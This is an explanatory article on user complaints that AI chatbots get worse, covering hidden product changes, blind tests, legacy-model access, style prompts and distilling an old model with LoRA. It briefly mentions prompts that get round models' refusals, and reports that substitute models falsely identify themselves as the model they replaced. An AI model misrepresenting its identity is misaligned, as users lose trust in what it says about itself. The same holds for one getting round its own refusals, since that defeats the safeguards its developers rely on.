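This is good evidence that companies' models have become more alike, particularly at brainstorming. The size of the change is less certain, because Patel and colleagues turned each list of uses into one embedding, and a shared layout or similar length could have made the lists look closer than their ideas were. They collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so they didn't measure whether each model repeats itself more than its predecessor did. They also didn't ask anyone whether the answers had become better or worse.

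No published study seems to have given the same writing tasks to successive releases of one model family and had readers judge the results blind. The closest for ChatGPT is a much narrower analysis by the company Parse, which Fogarty describes. Parse sent the same 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models and found that the word "I'd" had become far more common in the answers. A habit like that could easily make a model sound more mechanical to people who notice it, but it has little to do with the quality of a story.

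People also made this complaint about earlier models. West and Potts note that in 2024 the editors of *I Am Code*, a 2023 book of AI poetry, thought models' poems had gotten worse as companies aligned them more. Friedman now says the models of 2024 and 2025 sounded less robotic. Both could be right if AI writing has been declining steadily, but habit may also explain part of the complaint.

The complaint is more serious for some kinds of writing than others. Sameness does little harm in emails, summaries and reports, and none of this evidence suggests that newer models write them worse. Users have good reason to complain about brainstorming, because different companies' models increasingly offer similar ideas, so trying a second chatbot may not help much. Post-training probably does make poetry and literary fiction more conventional, and readers who value originality have reason to be disappointed,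 but it is still unclear whether the latest models are worse at them than GPT-4o was.

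## How can anyone tell whether a model has changed?

A user who says that ChatGPT got worse last week may well be right, even if the model's name is the same and OpenAI has announced nothing. OpenAI may have changed the weights or another part of the product, such as the system prompt. But the user may instead have gotten several bad answers by chance, started asking for harder things, or begun to notice mistakes after reading that the model was getting worse.

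### Telling the causes apart

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| New weights | Old prompts get consistently different replies, with the same instructions and settings |
| Another layer | The app's replies change, but the same snapshot in the API answers as before |
| Random variation | Replies from a single day differ as much as old and new replies do |
| Harder requests | Old prompts still work as often as they used to |
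| Expectation | The difference disappears when the user doesn't know which reply is new |

Random variation alone could produce a lot of complaints. Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of the tasks that programmers give it, and each programmer gives it ten a week. Each programmer will see it fail at least four of the ten in about one week out of eight, even if the model hasn't changed. If 10,000 programmers use the model, about 1,200 of them will see that many failures in any given week, and they are the most likely to post about it.

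Harder requests can have a similar effect. If a model succeeds at 95 per cent of easy tasks and 60 per cent of hard ones, its overall success rate falls from 88 to 77.5 per cent when a user who has come to trust it raises the share of hard tasks from a fifth to a half. Rerunning each old prompt several times guards against both mistakes.

Expectation affects experts too. Joanne Jang, who used to lead OpenAI's model behaviour team, joked on X after leaving the company that somebody had quantised "my" Astra, 凤凰网 reported. Jang knows better than most people how such a model should sound, but she no longer had the inside access to check whether it had changed.

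Counting tokens can provide firmer evidence. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) examined complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol using head-to-head contests on real work. Earlier versions used about as many reasoning tokens as their opponents, but the 6.2 versions used far fewer. Differences in the difficulty of requests are unlikely to explain this, because each model was compared with its opponents in the same contests. The counts can't show whether OpenAI limited the models' reasoning to save money, as micjm suspects, or trained them to reach an answer in fewer steps.

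### Changes behind an unchanged name

A real change can go unexplained for weeks, as happened when OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's thinking time. The first cuts took effect on 10 January 2026, but OpenAI's release notes have no entry for that date. OpenAI explained the cuts on 4 February, when the notes first mentioned that it had cut the Extended setting by accident. They also reported another small cut to the Standard setting on 3 February. A subscriber who complained in mid-January that Extended had got worse was right, though OpenAI may not yet have known about the cut.

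On 22 January, while this was happening, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's personality and announced the change the same day. Someone who used both Instant and Thinking that month could have noticed a new tone in one and hastier answers in the other, and reasonably but wrongly concluded that OpenAI had replaced the model.

Switching between models is harder to notice because it affects only some messages. In September 2025, GPT-4o's users worked out that another model was answering when they wrote about their feelings. On 3 October, OpenAI began sending messages with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model if the user had chosen a model that doesn't reason. OpenAI's note on the change doesn't name GPT-4o, but GPT-4o fits that description. OpenAI also said that people could ask ChatGPT which model was active, but this helps only those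 who already suspect a switch.

In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, complained that GPT-5.6 Sol had started losing track of long jobs. They had found that its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once, had shrunk from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. According to the complaints, an OpenAI employee had explained on X that the larger window was using up subscribers' allowances faster than intended, and that the company would bring it back within days. Users were still asking for it in August. This change was much easier to prove than a change of tone because users could read the new limit in the tool's configuration.

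Settings like these can greatly affect a model's performance. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games. The model scored 13.3 per cent with the benchmark's official set-up and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and Codex. One of these keeps the model's earlier reasoning available as it goes on. A user who saw this difference in performance would probably assume that it was a different model.

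In March 2026, a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, caused Claude to lose some of its earlier reasoning, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. To make resuming a session cheaper, the software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, after the session had been idle for an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users correctly complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

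The bug overlapped with a deliberate change. On 4 March Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because on high the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April and fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt to keep final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. It removed the instruction on 20 April after scores fell 3 per cent on one of a broader set of tests. None of this affected developers who used the same models through the API.

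Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first neither its staff's use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments had helped hide the bug. According to Fortune (2026), executives initially attributed the problems to changes listed in the company's public changelog. Anthropic published its full account on 23 April.

No individual user could have reliably noticed a drop as small as the one in Anthropic's test. If a model's success rate falls from 80 to 77 per cent, a tester needs roughly 2,900 tasks with each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. People who complained between 16 and 20 April were therefore either reacting to something else or using Claude for work that the line harmed more than the test suggested. The number of complaints between 11 and 15 April would also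 be interesting, because none of the three changes affected users of the latest version on those days.

Anthropic's three bugs of August and September 2025 were even more confusing because they affected different models at different times. From 5 August, a routing error sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones. At first it affected only 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Winsome Marketing. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16 per cent two days later. InfoQ reported that the other two bugs corrupted replies from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for four days and from Sonnet 4 for nine, and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

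Even a low error rate can affect many people. If 0.8 per cent of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 100 has a 55 per cent chance of getting at least one bad reply. Customers on Google's Vertex AI hardly encountered the problem. A Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's post, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), quotes the company as saying that the routing error affected fewer than 0.0004 per cent of requests there. Two developers using Sonnet 4 that week could therefore have given opposite but accurate accounts of its quality.

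These cases show that complaints are sometimes correct even when the provider's tests find nothing. They do not show how often this happens, because a company that investigates complaints and finds no fault has little reason to publish a post-mortem.

Anthropic has said that it never intentionally degrades the quality of its models because of demand or other factors. Neither episode shows that this is false, but the statement rules out less than many users would assume. When the company lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium, it already knew from its own tests that the model was slightly less intelligent at that setting. It made the change to save time and tokens, and told users so. Users who kept the default got slightly worse work than they had the day before.

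### Studies that measured the complaints

Measurements can also make a change in behaviour look like a loss of capability. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether certain numbers, all of them prime, were prime. The March version was right 97.6 per cent of the time and the June version 2.4 per cent, which many people took as proof that GPT-4 had become stupid. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that the March version called almost any number prime and the June version almost none, so neither could really do the task. GPT-4's behaviour had changed enormously with no sign of lost capability, but such a change could still break a program that depended on the old behaviour.

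GPT-4o's admirers often say that its successors have no empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist designed 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks, loneliness and self-harm. GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5 mini each went through every conversation five times, giving ten replies each time. An AI judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

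| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.115). The newer models were better at noticing that somebody was in danger, but more likely to give advice that should come from professionals under the scoring rules. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5 mini scored 7.64.

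The difference was more serious than the averages show in a conversation with a minor who discloses self-harm. GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5 mini never fell below 7.8. This supports the safety case for retiring GPT-4o more directly than the lawyers' selected transcripts do, though it comes from five runs of one script.

The finding about empathy is a less convincing answer to the users. All three models had a system prompt telling them to "be warm", which would shrink any difference in their default warmth. Nearly all the scores were close to the top of the scale, leaving a judge little room to distinguish good replies from excellent ones. The models also ran through the API, without ChatGPT's instructions or the user's history. Most subscribers who lost GPT-4o moved to a larger model than GPT-5 mini.

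Keeman and Keeman also did not ask GPT-4o's users to rate the replies. They conclude that what people perceived as lost empathy was really the shift from a cautious model that missed crises to an alert one that sometimes says too much. They may be right, but a person who misses GPT-4o's jokes, emoji and long, chatty replies might also call the new model less empathetic, and a clinical scale doesn't measure any of these. The study is fairly good evidence that the newer models can still recognise and respond to feelings, but it doesn't show whether talking to them feels the same.

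Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied opinions about models instead of the models themselves. They collected 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. For posts that mentioned only one AI model or provider, they used a language model to classify the sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. They compared posts from before and after each release.

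Over the whole three years, the share of negative posts about OpenAI rose from 27 to 46 per cent, even though its models became far more capable, so the mood on Reddit is a poor measure of capability. Anthropic's negative share fell from 49 to 27 per cent between late 2023 and late 2025, a period that includes the weeks when bugs were making Claude worse.

GPT-5 met with a backlash, but opinion recovered with GPT-5.1. This fits the idea that part of the anger was about losing the old model without warning, but OpenAI also made GPT-5.1 warmer, so people may simply have liked it more. Factors other than the model itself can also affect opinion. Discussion of Grok 3 was partly about politics and its maker. After DeepSeek released R1, the share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points because some people worried about censorship, access and reliability, even though many others praised its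 engineering.

The classifier was reasonably accurate, with an F1 score of 0.82 against the majority view of three human readers. Comparing posts from before and after a release is harder, because different people write them. A launch can attract newcomers who dislike the model or prompt satisfied users who rarely post to speak up, so the share of positive or negative posts can change without anyone changing their mind. After OpenAI's releases, the positive share rose by an average of 0.9 points and the negative share fell by 0.5, and changes that small could easily come from a different mix of people.

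### A blind test with thirty pairs

Users can test their own impressions at home. The test needs 30 prompts, each with one reply from the old model and one from the new. A friend or a short script removes the labels and tosses a coin to decide the order of each pair, and the user guesses which reply is old. Someone who can't tell them apart has a 50 per cent chance of being right each time. The probability of getting at least 20 right by luck is

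Σ C(30, *k*) / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.049, summing over *k* from 20 to 30

where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of 30. A score of 20 or more would therefore happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. For 19 or more, it is 10 per cent.

Comparing a retired ChatGPT model with its replacement requires replies saved before the old model was removed. Once OpenAI removes a model from ChatGPT, users can't prompt it there, and continuing an old conversation brings replies from a newer model. The API may still offer a snapshot, but GPT-4o's snapshots are not quite the same as the versions ChatGPT users knew.

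The retired model's replies in old chats make poor test material. Users may recognise a reply because they remember reading it, rather than by its style. They also tend to keep the conversations they liked, so the test compares the old model's best replies with the new model's average ones. If old chats are all that remains, it is better to use 30 consecutive replies than 30 favourites, and to have someone else who knew the old model do the guessing.

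The best time to prepare for a comparison is after a model's retirement is announced but before it happens. The user runs 30 ordinary prompts and saves the first reply to each without reading it. People who like GPT-5.6 Sol can do this in ChatGPT until 23 December 2026. Anyone worried about unannounced changes could save a new set of replies every month and compare the latest with an earlier one.

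Both sets of replies should come from temporary chats, so that memory does not affect them, with personal instructions switched off and similar thinking settings. Prompts should avoid the news because the answers reveal their dates. It also helps to try the procedure first on two sets of replies that the same model wrote on the same day. If the guesser scores well above 15, the guesses are based on something other than the model, such as the way the friend copied the text.

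Users can sometimes compare the old and new versions directly, without saved replies. The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*. Subscribers could therefore try both versions for a while, though those products probably also had different system prompts and tools.

A low score does not show that the models are the same. Somebody who can pick the old model's reply 60 per cent of the time is detecting a real difference, but has only a 29 per cent chance of getting at least 20 right out of 30. For somebody who can pick it 75 per cent of the time, the chance is 89 per cent. The test usually detects obvious changes but will miss most subtle ones unless the user compares several hundred pairs.

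A high score shows only that the user can recognise some difference between the two sets of replies, and that difference may just be that the new model uses fewer emoji. Removing the emoji and bullet points from both sets and running the test again would show whether the user can tell the models apart without them. The test can't show whether the provider changed the weights, the system prompt or the router. If its 30 prompts are all about recipes and emails, it also can't show whether the model writes fiction differently.

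Guessing which reply came from the old model also can't show which model is better. To test that, the user should choose the better reply in each pair before guessing which is old, because it is hard to judge fairly after recognising a favourite model's reply. Someone who identifies the old reply in 28 of 30 pairs but prefers it in only 15 has found a real change but no evidence that it made the replies worse.

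Groups of users can mislead readers if they share only their high scores. If 20 people run the test on a model that hasn't changed, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them will score 20 or more. If only that person posts a result, readers will see what looks like proof that the model has changed.

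## How much of an old version can prompts and settings recover?

It makes sense to check first whether a company still offers the old model, because no prompt can substitute for the original weights. Several models that users think are gone are still available, mostly to developers and business customers. If the old model really is gone, settings and instructions can bring a newer one closer to it in tone and layout, but they affect its judgement much less.

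### Where old versions are still available

Until 14 January 2027, anyone with an OpenAI developer account and a chat program that can connect to the API can request GPT-4o's August or November 2024 snapshot by name. GPT-4o's standard price has been $2.50 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, so short conversations cost almost nothing. Long ones cost more because the program resends the whole conversation with every message. If each message has 100 tokens and each reply 300, a conversation of 40 exchanges uses 316,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output, which cost about 91 cents. One such conversation every evening would cost about $27 a month, before any discount for repeated input.

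After the shutdown, developers may "in some cases" be able to buy dedicated capacity from OpenAI's sales team. OpenAI doesn't publish a price, but the sixteen GPUs in the earlier example cost $28,800 a month, so probably only companies could afford this, unless a large group of users paid for it together.

Changing hosts doesn't help with GPT-4o. Microsoft's June 2026 schedule ended ordinary access on its cloud on 1 October, more than three months before OpenAI's date, though customers who had trained their own version of the August snapshot can run it there until October 2027. Microsoft plans to keep GPT-5 eight weeks longer than OpenAI and GPT-5.1 six weeks longer. However, it closes a model to new customers a year after launch, so both should now be closed to anyone who has never used them there. It grants no extensions. Many customers also have to change a setting to stop Microsoft from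 automatically replacing a retired model, as it did in March 2026 when it moved some GPT-4o users to GPT-5.1.

Amazon's cloud is more useful for people who miss a Claude model. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Bedrock will keep offering Claude Opus 4.1 for five months after Anthropic retired it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for four. Only existing customers can use them, and a customer who makes no requests for 15 days may lose access. Anthropic can also raise the price for the last few months.

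Claude Opus 4.5 may be the best candidate for this route. It leaves Anthropic's API on 22 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). AWS normally gives six months' notice and had not announced an end date in early November, so customers who already use Opus 4.5 on Bedrock should have it until at least May.

Large organisations once had another way to use older models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets administrators add these models to the menu, within the organisation's usual credits and limits. In June 2026 the page still listed GPT-4o as available, although it also stated that the model had been retired in February. OpenAI says elsewhere that GPT-4o was no longer available on any plan after 3 April. The list also included GPT-4.5 and o3, which OpenAI had scheduled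 for removal that summer, so the setting probably adds few models now.

| Route | Who can use it | Cost | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in OpenAI's API | Any developer | Per token | 14 Jan 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's API | Any developer | Per token | 1 Apr 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 on Microsoft's cloud | Existing customers | Per token | 15 May 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 on Bedrock | Existing customers, in three US regions | Per token, possibly at a higher price since October | 8 Jan 2027 |
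| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock | Existing customers | Per token, possibly at a higher price from January | 8 Apr 2027 |
| Claude Opus 3 in the Claude app | Paying subscribers | Included in the subscription | None announced |
| Dedicated capacity from OpenAI | Some developers | Not published | By agreement |

A snapshot in the API may still feel different from the model in the app. Neither of the remaining GPT-4o snapshots is the later version that ChatGPT subscribers lost, and the API leaves out ChatGPT's system prompt, memory and tools. Users can paste their custom instructions and saved memories into their own system prompt, but they would have to guess at the instructions OpenAI wrote. Opus 3 subscribers avoid most of these differences because they still use the model in Anthropic's app.

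### Settings in newer models

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT, it said it was retiring the model partly because new controls over the assistant's manner were now in place.

ChatGPT has seven base styles: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI illustrates them with replies to a user who asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message. In the Efficient style, ChatGPT replies, "You are assuming intent from silence." In the Friendly style, it says "Probably", then adds that this is "not a moral failing". Friendly, which OpenAI describes as warm and chatty, is the obvious first choice for people who miss GPT-4o.

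Users can also choose more, less or the default amount of warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. OpenAI added these four controls on 19 December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. With seven base styles, they allow 567 combinations. The emoji and list controls are probably the most predictable, because anyone can see whether they worked. A warmer setting may not produce the kind of warmth somebody remembers. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* defines more warmth as sounding more sincere and kind, which could describe many different personalities.

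OpenAI says the base styles, such as Friendly, also don't control some kinds of content, including email drafts and social media posts, where ChatGPT follows the request and its context instead. Someone who liked GPT-4o's short stories will probably have to describe that style in the request, because choosing Friendly may change only the chat around the story.

Custom instructions are more flexible because users write them in their own words. Memory adds facts and preferences from earlier chats. These layers can conflict. For example, a saved preference for serious answers may weaken or override a playful base style, so checking old memories can help when a setting doesn't seem to work.

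Claude has similar features. Anthropic recommends turning on memory and letting Claude search past chats, or creating a project with its own instructions and background files. Google's Gemini app also accepts standing instructions and lets users build Gems, assistants with instructions for a particular purpose.

Anthropic sensibly advises people losing a model to start trying newer ones as soon as the retirement is announced, and to compare them on the conversations that matter most. People who can't describe what they liked can ask Claude to read some favourite chats and write instructions for itself. Anthropic admits that these steps "can only go so far" towards recreating a particular model.

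### Turning saved replies into instructions

Suppose a user has five replies in which GPT-4o gave advice about everyday problems. Describing what those replies have in common gives the new model clearer instructions than asking it to "be warm and funny, like before," which could mean many things.

| Feature | What the five replies show | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | About 12 words on average, with some fragments | Keep most sentences near 12 words and use an occasional fragment |
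| Structure | Four begin with a detail from the user's message; none uses headings | Begin with something specific I said, then write two to four short paragraphs without headings or lists |
| Humour | Three contain one dry joke about the situation | Make at most one dry joke, about the situation and never about me |
| Disagreement | Two disagree, and both give a reason early | If you think I'm wrong, say so by the second paragraph and explain why |

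The user then adds two of the replies as samples, labelled as examples of style, not content. One should include a joke and the other should disagree with the user. People tend to save replies that praised them, so using only favourites could bring back GPT-4o's flattery along with its charm.

The user can then test the instructions on requests unlike those in the samples, such as a ruined dinner, a quarrel at work and a worrying letter from a doctor. At first, every reply may include a joke, even the one about the doctor's letter. The user could change the humour line to allow jokes only when the message is light-hearted. If every reply starts with the same phrase as one of the samples, the user can add a line that forbids reusing the samples' wording.

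It helps to change one line at a time and run each request several times, since replies vary by chance. The new model's replies can be checked against the three unused replies, which weren't included in its prompt. Once the instructions seem right, a blind test can show whether the user can still tell the difference.

### How well models imitate a style

Most experiments on imitation ask models to copy human writers. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, on reviews by 100 Amazon customers. The models were given reviews by each customer and asked to write new ones in the same style. One prompt gave minimal instructions, and another explained which features of style to copy.

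The researchers used software that turns a text's style into a list of numbers, and measured the cosine distance between lists. Two human-written reviews were 0.20 apart on average if the same person wrote both, and 0.37 apart if different people did. The researchers therefore counted an imitation as successful if it was less than about 0.26 from the original.

Most of the models struggled to get that close. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than the human reviewers repeated themselves. A user who tries the same thing may like the familiar phrases at first but tire of them as they recur. Gupta and Ishihara also found that models did better when an author's samples were consistent, but a distinctive style didn't reliably help. This is a reason to pick saved replies to similar requests, and to write separate instructions for fiction and advice.

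Informal writing seems to be harder to copy. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models given five samples of an ordinary person's writing imitated news articles and emails better than blogs and forum posts, which are looser and more personal. Casual chats with GPT-4o were closer in style to the blogs and forum posts.

Imitating another chatbot may be easier than imitating a person. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) had one model answer the first four turns of a conversation and another take over. A program trained to recognise models by their writing then tested whether the new replies came from the first model. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered a whole conversation, the program correctly ruled out Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 97 per cent of cases. When DeepSeek took over from Sonnet, this fell to 72 per cent. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from Sonnet's family, it fell from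 87 to 54 per cent.

The second model was copying the style of the earlier replies. When Tian had the same content rewritten in a third model's style, the new replies moved towards that third model. The original effect was almost as strong six turns after the switch.

People can use this by continuing an old conversation instead of starting a new one. ChatGPT now answers old GPT-4o chats with a newer model, and the chat contains many more samples of GPT-4o's writing than anyone would paste into a prompt. The effect can be small, though. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the first model and GPT-6 Luna as the second, detection fell only from 97 to 94 per cent. Formatting also accounted for 63 per cent of the effect when both models came from the same company. A classifier may therefore mistake a new model for GPT-4o because it copies GPT-4o's bold headings, even if the new model doesn't seem like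 GPT-4o to people familiar with the old one.

### Why the effect fades

Instructions tend to lose their influence as a conversation gets longer. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) assigned characters to models and found that the models kept to these characters less and less over long dialogues. Their measured personality traits moved back towards those of the same models without an assigned character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds.

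One suggested cause is that the instructions become a small part of the text the model processes. If the instructions take up 400 tokens and each exchange adds another 400, the instructions make up half of the text after one exchange and about 5 per cent after twenty. The model's own replies probably matter too. If a few slip into its default style, they become examples for the next one, so a wrong tone is worth correcting early.

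Repeating the instructions can help when a model drifts from the requested tone during a long conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost at once, others only after dozens of steps, and one barely changed. Compressing the earlier conversation into a summary, as many coding tools do to save space, didn't reliably fix the drift, but restating the instructions brought back the expected tone. Someone chatting with an assistant can similarly paste the style description in again every few exchanges or start a new chat.

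The subject of the conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of several subjects, without assigning the models a character. The models stayed close to their usual assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. A novelist who wants a steady editor therefore has a better chance than someone who wants the same companion every night, because conversations with a companion are the kind in which models are least stable.

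### Asking for several answers

Prompts can do more about repetitive ideas. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of the problem, also tested a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five stories and the probability of each. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for a single answer did, and more capable models tended to benefit more.

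The proposed explanation is that a request for one story produces the most typical story, while a request for a set of stories with probabilities produces a typical spread of stories, which is closer to what the model learned in pretraining. The percentages can be useful even if they are inaccurate. For example, a writer can ask for endings with a probability below 10 per cent and see what the model returns.

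Five complete stories take a long time to read, so it is more practical to ask for five one-sentence ideas and have the model write only the best one. This is probably the most effective prompt for people who find newer models predictable. But it won't make the prose sound like GPT-4o's, because the new model still writes in its own style unless the instructions change that too.

### What instructions can't change

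Sentence length, layout and emoji are easy to specify and check. Judgement is harder to specify, because a rule that allows one joke per reply can't also list every occasion on which a joke would hurt. GPT-4o's admirers often valued its sense of when to tease, when to ask a question and when to just agree that something was awful. Five samples contain only a few such decisions, and the new model has to make the rest.

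Keeman and Keeman gave GPT-4o and two newer models the same instruction to be warm. The models scored similarly for empathy but still differed in how they noticed danger and gave advice.

Prompts are similarly limited in recovering an old model's knowledge. A user can prompt a new model to ignore events after June 2024, when the training data for later versions of GPT-4o ended, but the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned from later data. It also can't restore an odd association or a partly memorized poem that only the old weights could produce.

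Style instructions also don't switch off safety training. OpenAI says changing ChatGPT's personality affects neither its abilities nor its safety rules. People sometimes find prompts that get around a model's refusals, but companies train against these, and separate filters may still block the exchange or a router may send it to a different model. Instructions are therefore unlikely to bring back the traits of GPT-4o that OpenAI now trains its models to avoid.

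Some people tell the new model to "be GPT-4o". Its imitation is based on whatever its training data included about GPT-4o, such as reviews, complaints, jokes about flattery and some replies that people posted online, because it has no access to GPT-4o's weights. It therefore reflects GPT-4o's reputation and is likely to exaggerate the emoji and compliments. The new model may also identify itself as GPT-4o, but this isn't evidence that the imitation is accurate. In Tian's tests, a system prompt could make every substitute identify itself as the model it had replaced, and DeepSeek identified itself as ChatGPT in 64 per cent of new conversations without any such prompt. Pasting in even two real GPT-4o replies and leaving out the name would work better.

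## Can users train another model to behave like the old one?

Users who saved enough of GPT-4o's replies can train another model on them to sound much like it. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. If the new model has open weights, they can keep using it for as long as they have a computer that can run it. But the copy learns phrasing more easily than judgement, and most of its knowledge comes from the model they started with.

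### How distillation works

The user collects the old model's replies, pairs each one with the messages that led to it, and fine-tunes an open-weight model to predict those replies. For a prompt *x* and a saved reply with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces

−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the new model's probability for the next token of the saved reply. A token that the new model considered 10 per cent likely adds 2.3 to the total, and one that it considered 50 per cent likely adds only 0.7. Training therefore makes GPT-4o's wording more likely, whether that wording was a good joke or an empty compliment.

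A saved chat holds much less information than the model's weights. Suppose GPT-4o would start a certain reply with "Oh no" half the time and "Ugh" a third of the time. Someone with full access to GPT-4o could train another model on those probabilities directly, but a saved chat shows only the one opening GPT-4o produced. The new model would need many similar chats to learn the proportions.

Training every weight of a large model also takes a lot of memory. At roughly 16 bytes per weight, which is typical, a model with 31 billion weights needs nearly 500 gigabytes. Hobbyists mostly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. As *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) explains, LoRA adds the product of two small tables of numbers to a large one:

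*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

*W*₀ is the original table, with *d* rows and *k* columns. *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, so the user trains *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *d* × *k*. For a 5,000 by 5,000 table with *r* = 16, that is 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The extra weights form a small file called an adapter, which works only with the model it was made for.

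### What it takes in practice

The online guide *How I fine-tuned my own AI companion from scratch* describes an attempt to rebuild Luca, a companion that ran on GPT-4o. Its author exported their ChatGPT history, converted it with a short script and trained Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B on 16,050 conversations. The finished model runs on the author's PC.

By a rough estimate, this kind of training is affordable. If each conversation has 1,500 tokens, the whole set has about 24 million. A rented GPU that processes 1,000 tokens a second would need about 20 hours to go through the set three times, which costs $50 at the earlier example's price of $2.50 an hour. Beginners will probably need several attempts, so a few hundred dollars is a safer budget. The time they spend cleaning the data and fixing software is a bigger burden than the money.

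A good home computer can run the model. Its 31 billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes when rounded to 4 bits each, so they fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. *Fine-Tuning Gemma 4 on Apple Silicon*, by the software company FlowHunt, describes training an adapter for the same model on a MacBook Pro with 96 gigabytes of memory. People with cheaper machines can use smaller models. The scripts in *persona model trainer* can train a 4-billion-weight version of Gemma on an 8-gigabyte graphics card.

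Better hardware doesn't remove all the difficulties. The online community IrregularChat had an Nvidia B200 data-centre GPU to train a model on 4,178 records, mostly from its own notes and documents. It settled on Gemma 4 31B after considering three larger models. Training one with 72 billion weights ran out of memory even at 4 bits, and the other two, each with more than 100 billion, needed newer software than most training tools supported.

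### What the copy learns

The best-known test of this approach had fairly encouraging results for style but discouraging ones for ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's replies, including those in about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70 per cent of the best copy's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

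The copies did much worse when the researchers checked facts. When one copy was asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, it gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong. Training on the shared conversations didn't improve the copies' scores on general knowledge, coding or factual questions, and sometimes lowered them. Adding more conversations hardly changed the crowd workers' ratings either, whereas starting from a larger model helped a lot.

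This result is less discouraging for GPT-4o's admirers than the paper's title suggests. Most of them want a copy with its manner, and they don't need the copy to gain knowledge from their chats. They can also start from much better open models than Gudibande and colleagues had in 2023. However, the crowd workers in the study chose the reply they preferred and weren't asked which one sounded like ChatGPT. People who had talked to the original every night for a year would notice differences much more easily.

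Later work has qualified the finding. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes Lion, a model trained on ChatGPT's output in several rounds instead of one. Lion improved on earlier copies but still trailed ChatGPT at difficult reasoning. It also did poorly in long conversations because its training data contained only single exchanges. Whole conversations are therefore better training data for rebuilding a companion.

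*InterviewSim* (2026) used language models to imitate 100 people based on their interviews. It trained a LoRA adapter for each person on about 1,375 questions and answers, using a model with 8 billion weights, and compared the results with putting examples in the prompt.

| Measure | Examples in the prompt | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of personality | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 75.4% | 79.0% |
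| Contradictions (lower is better) | 13.8% | 16.6% |

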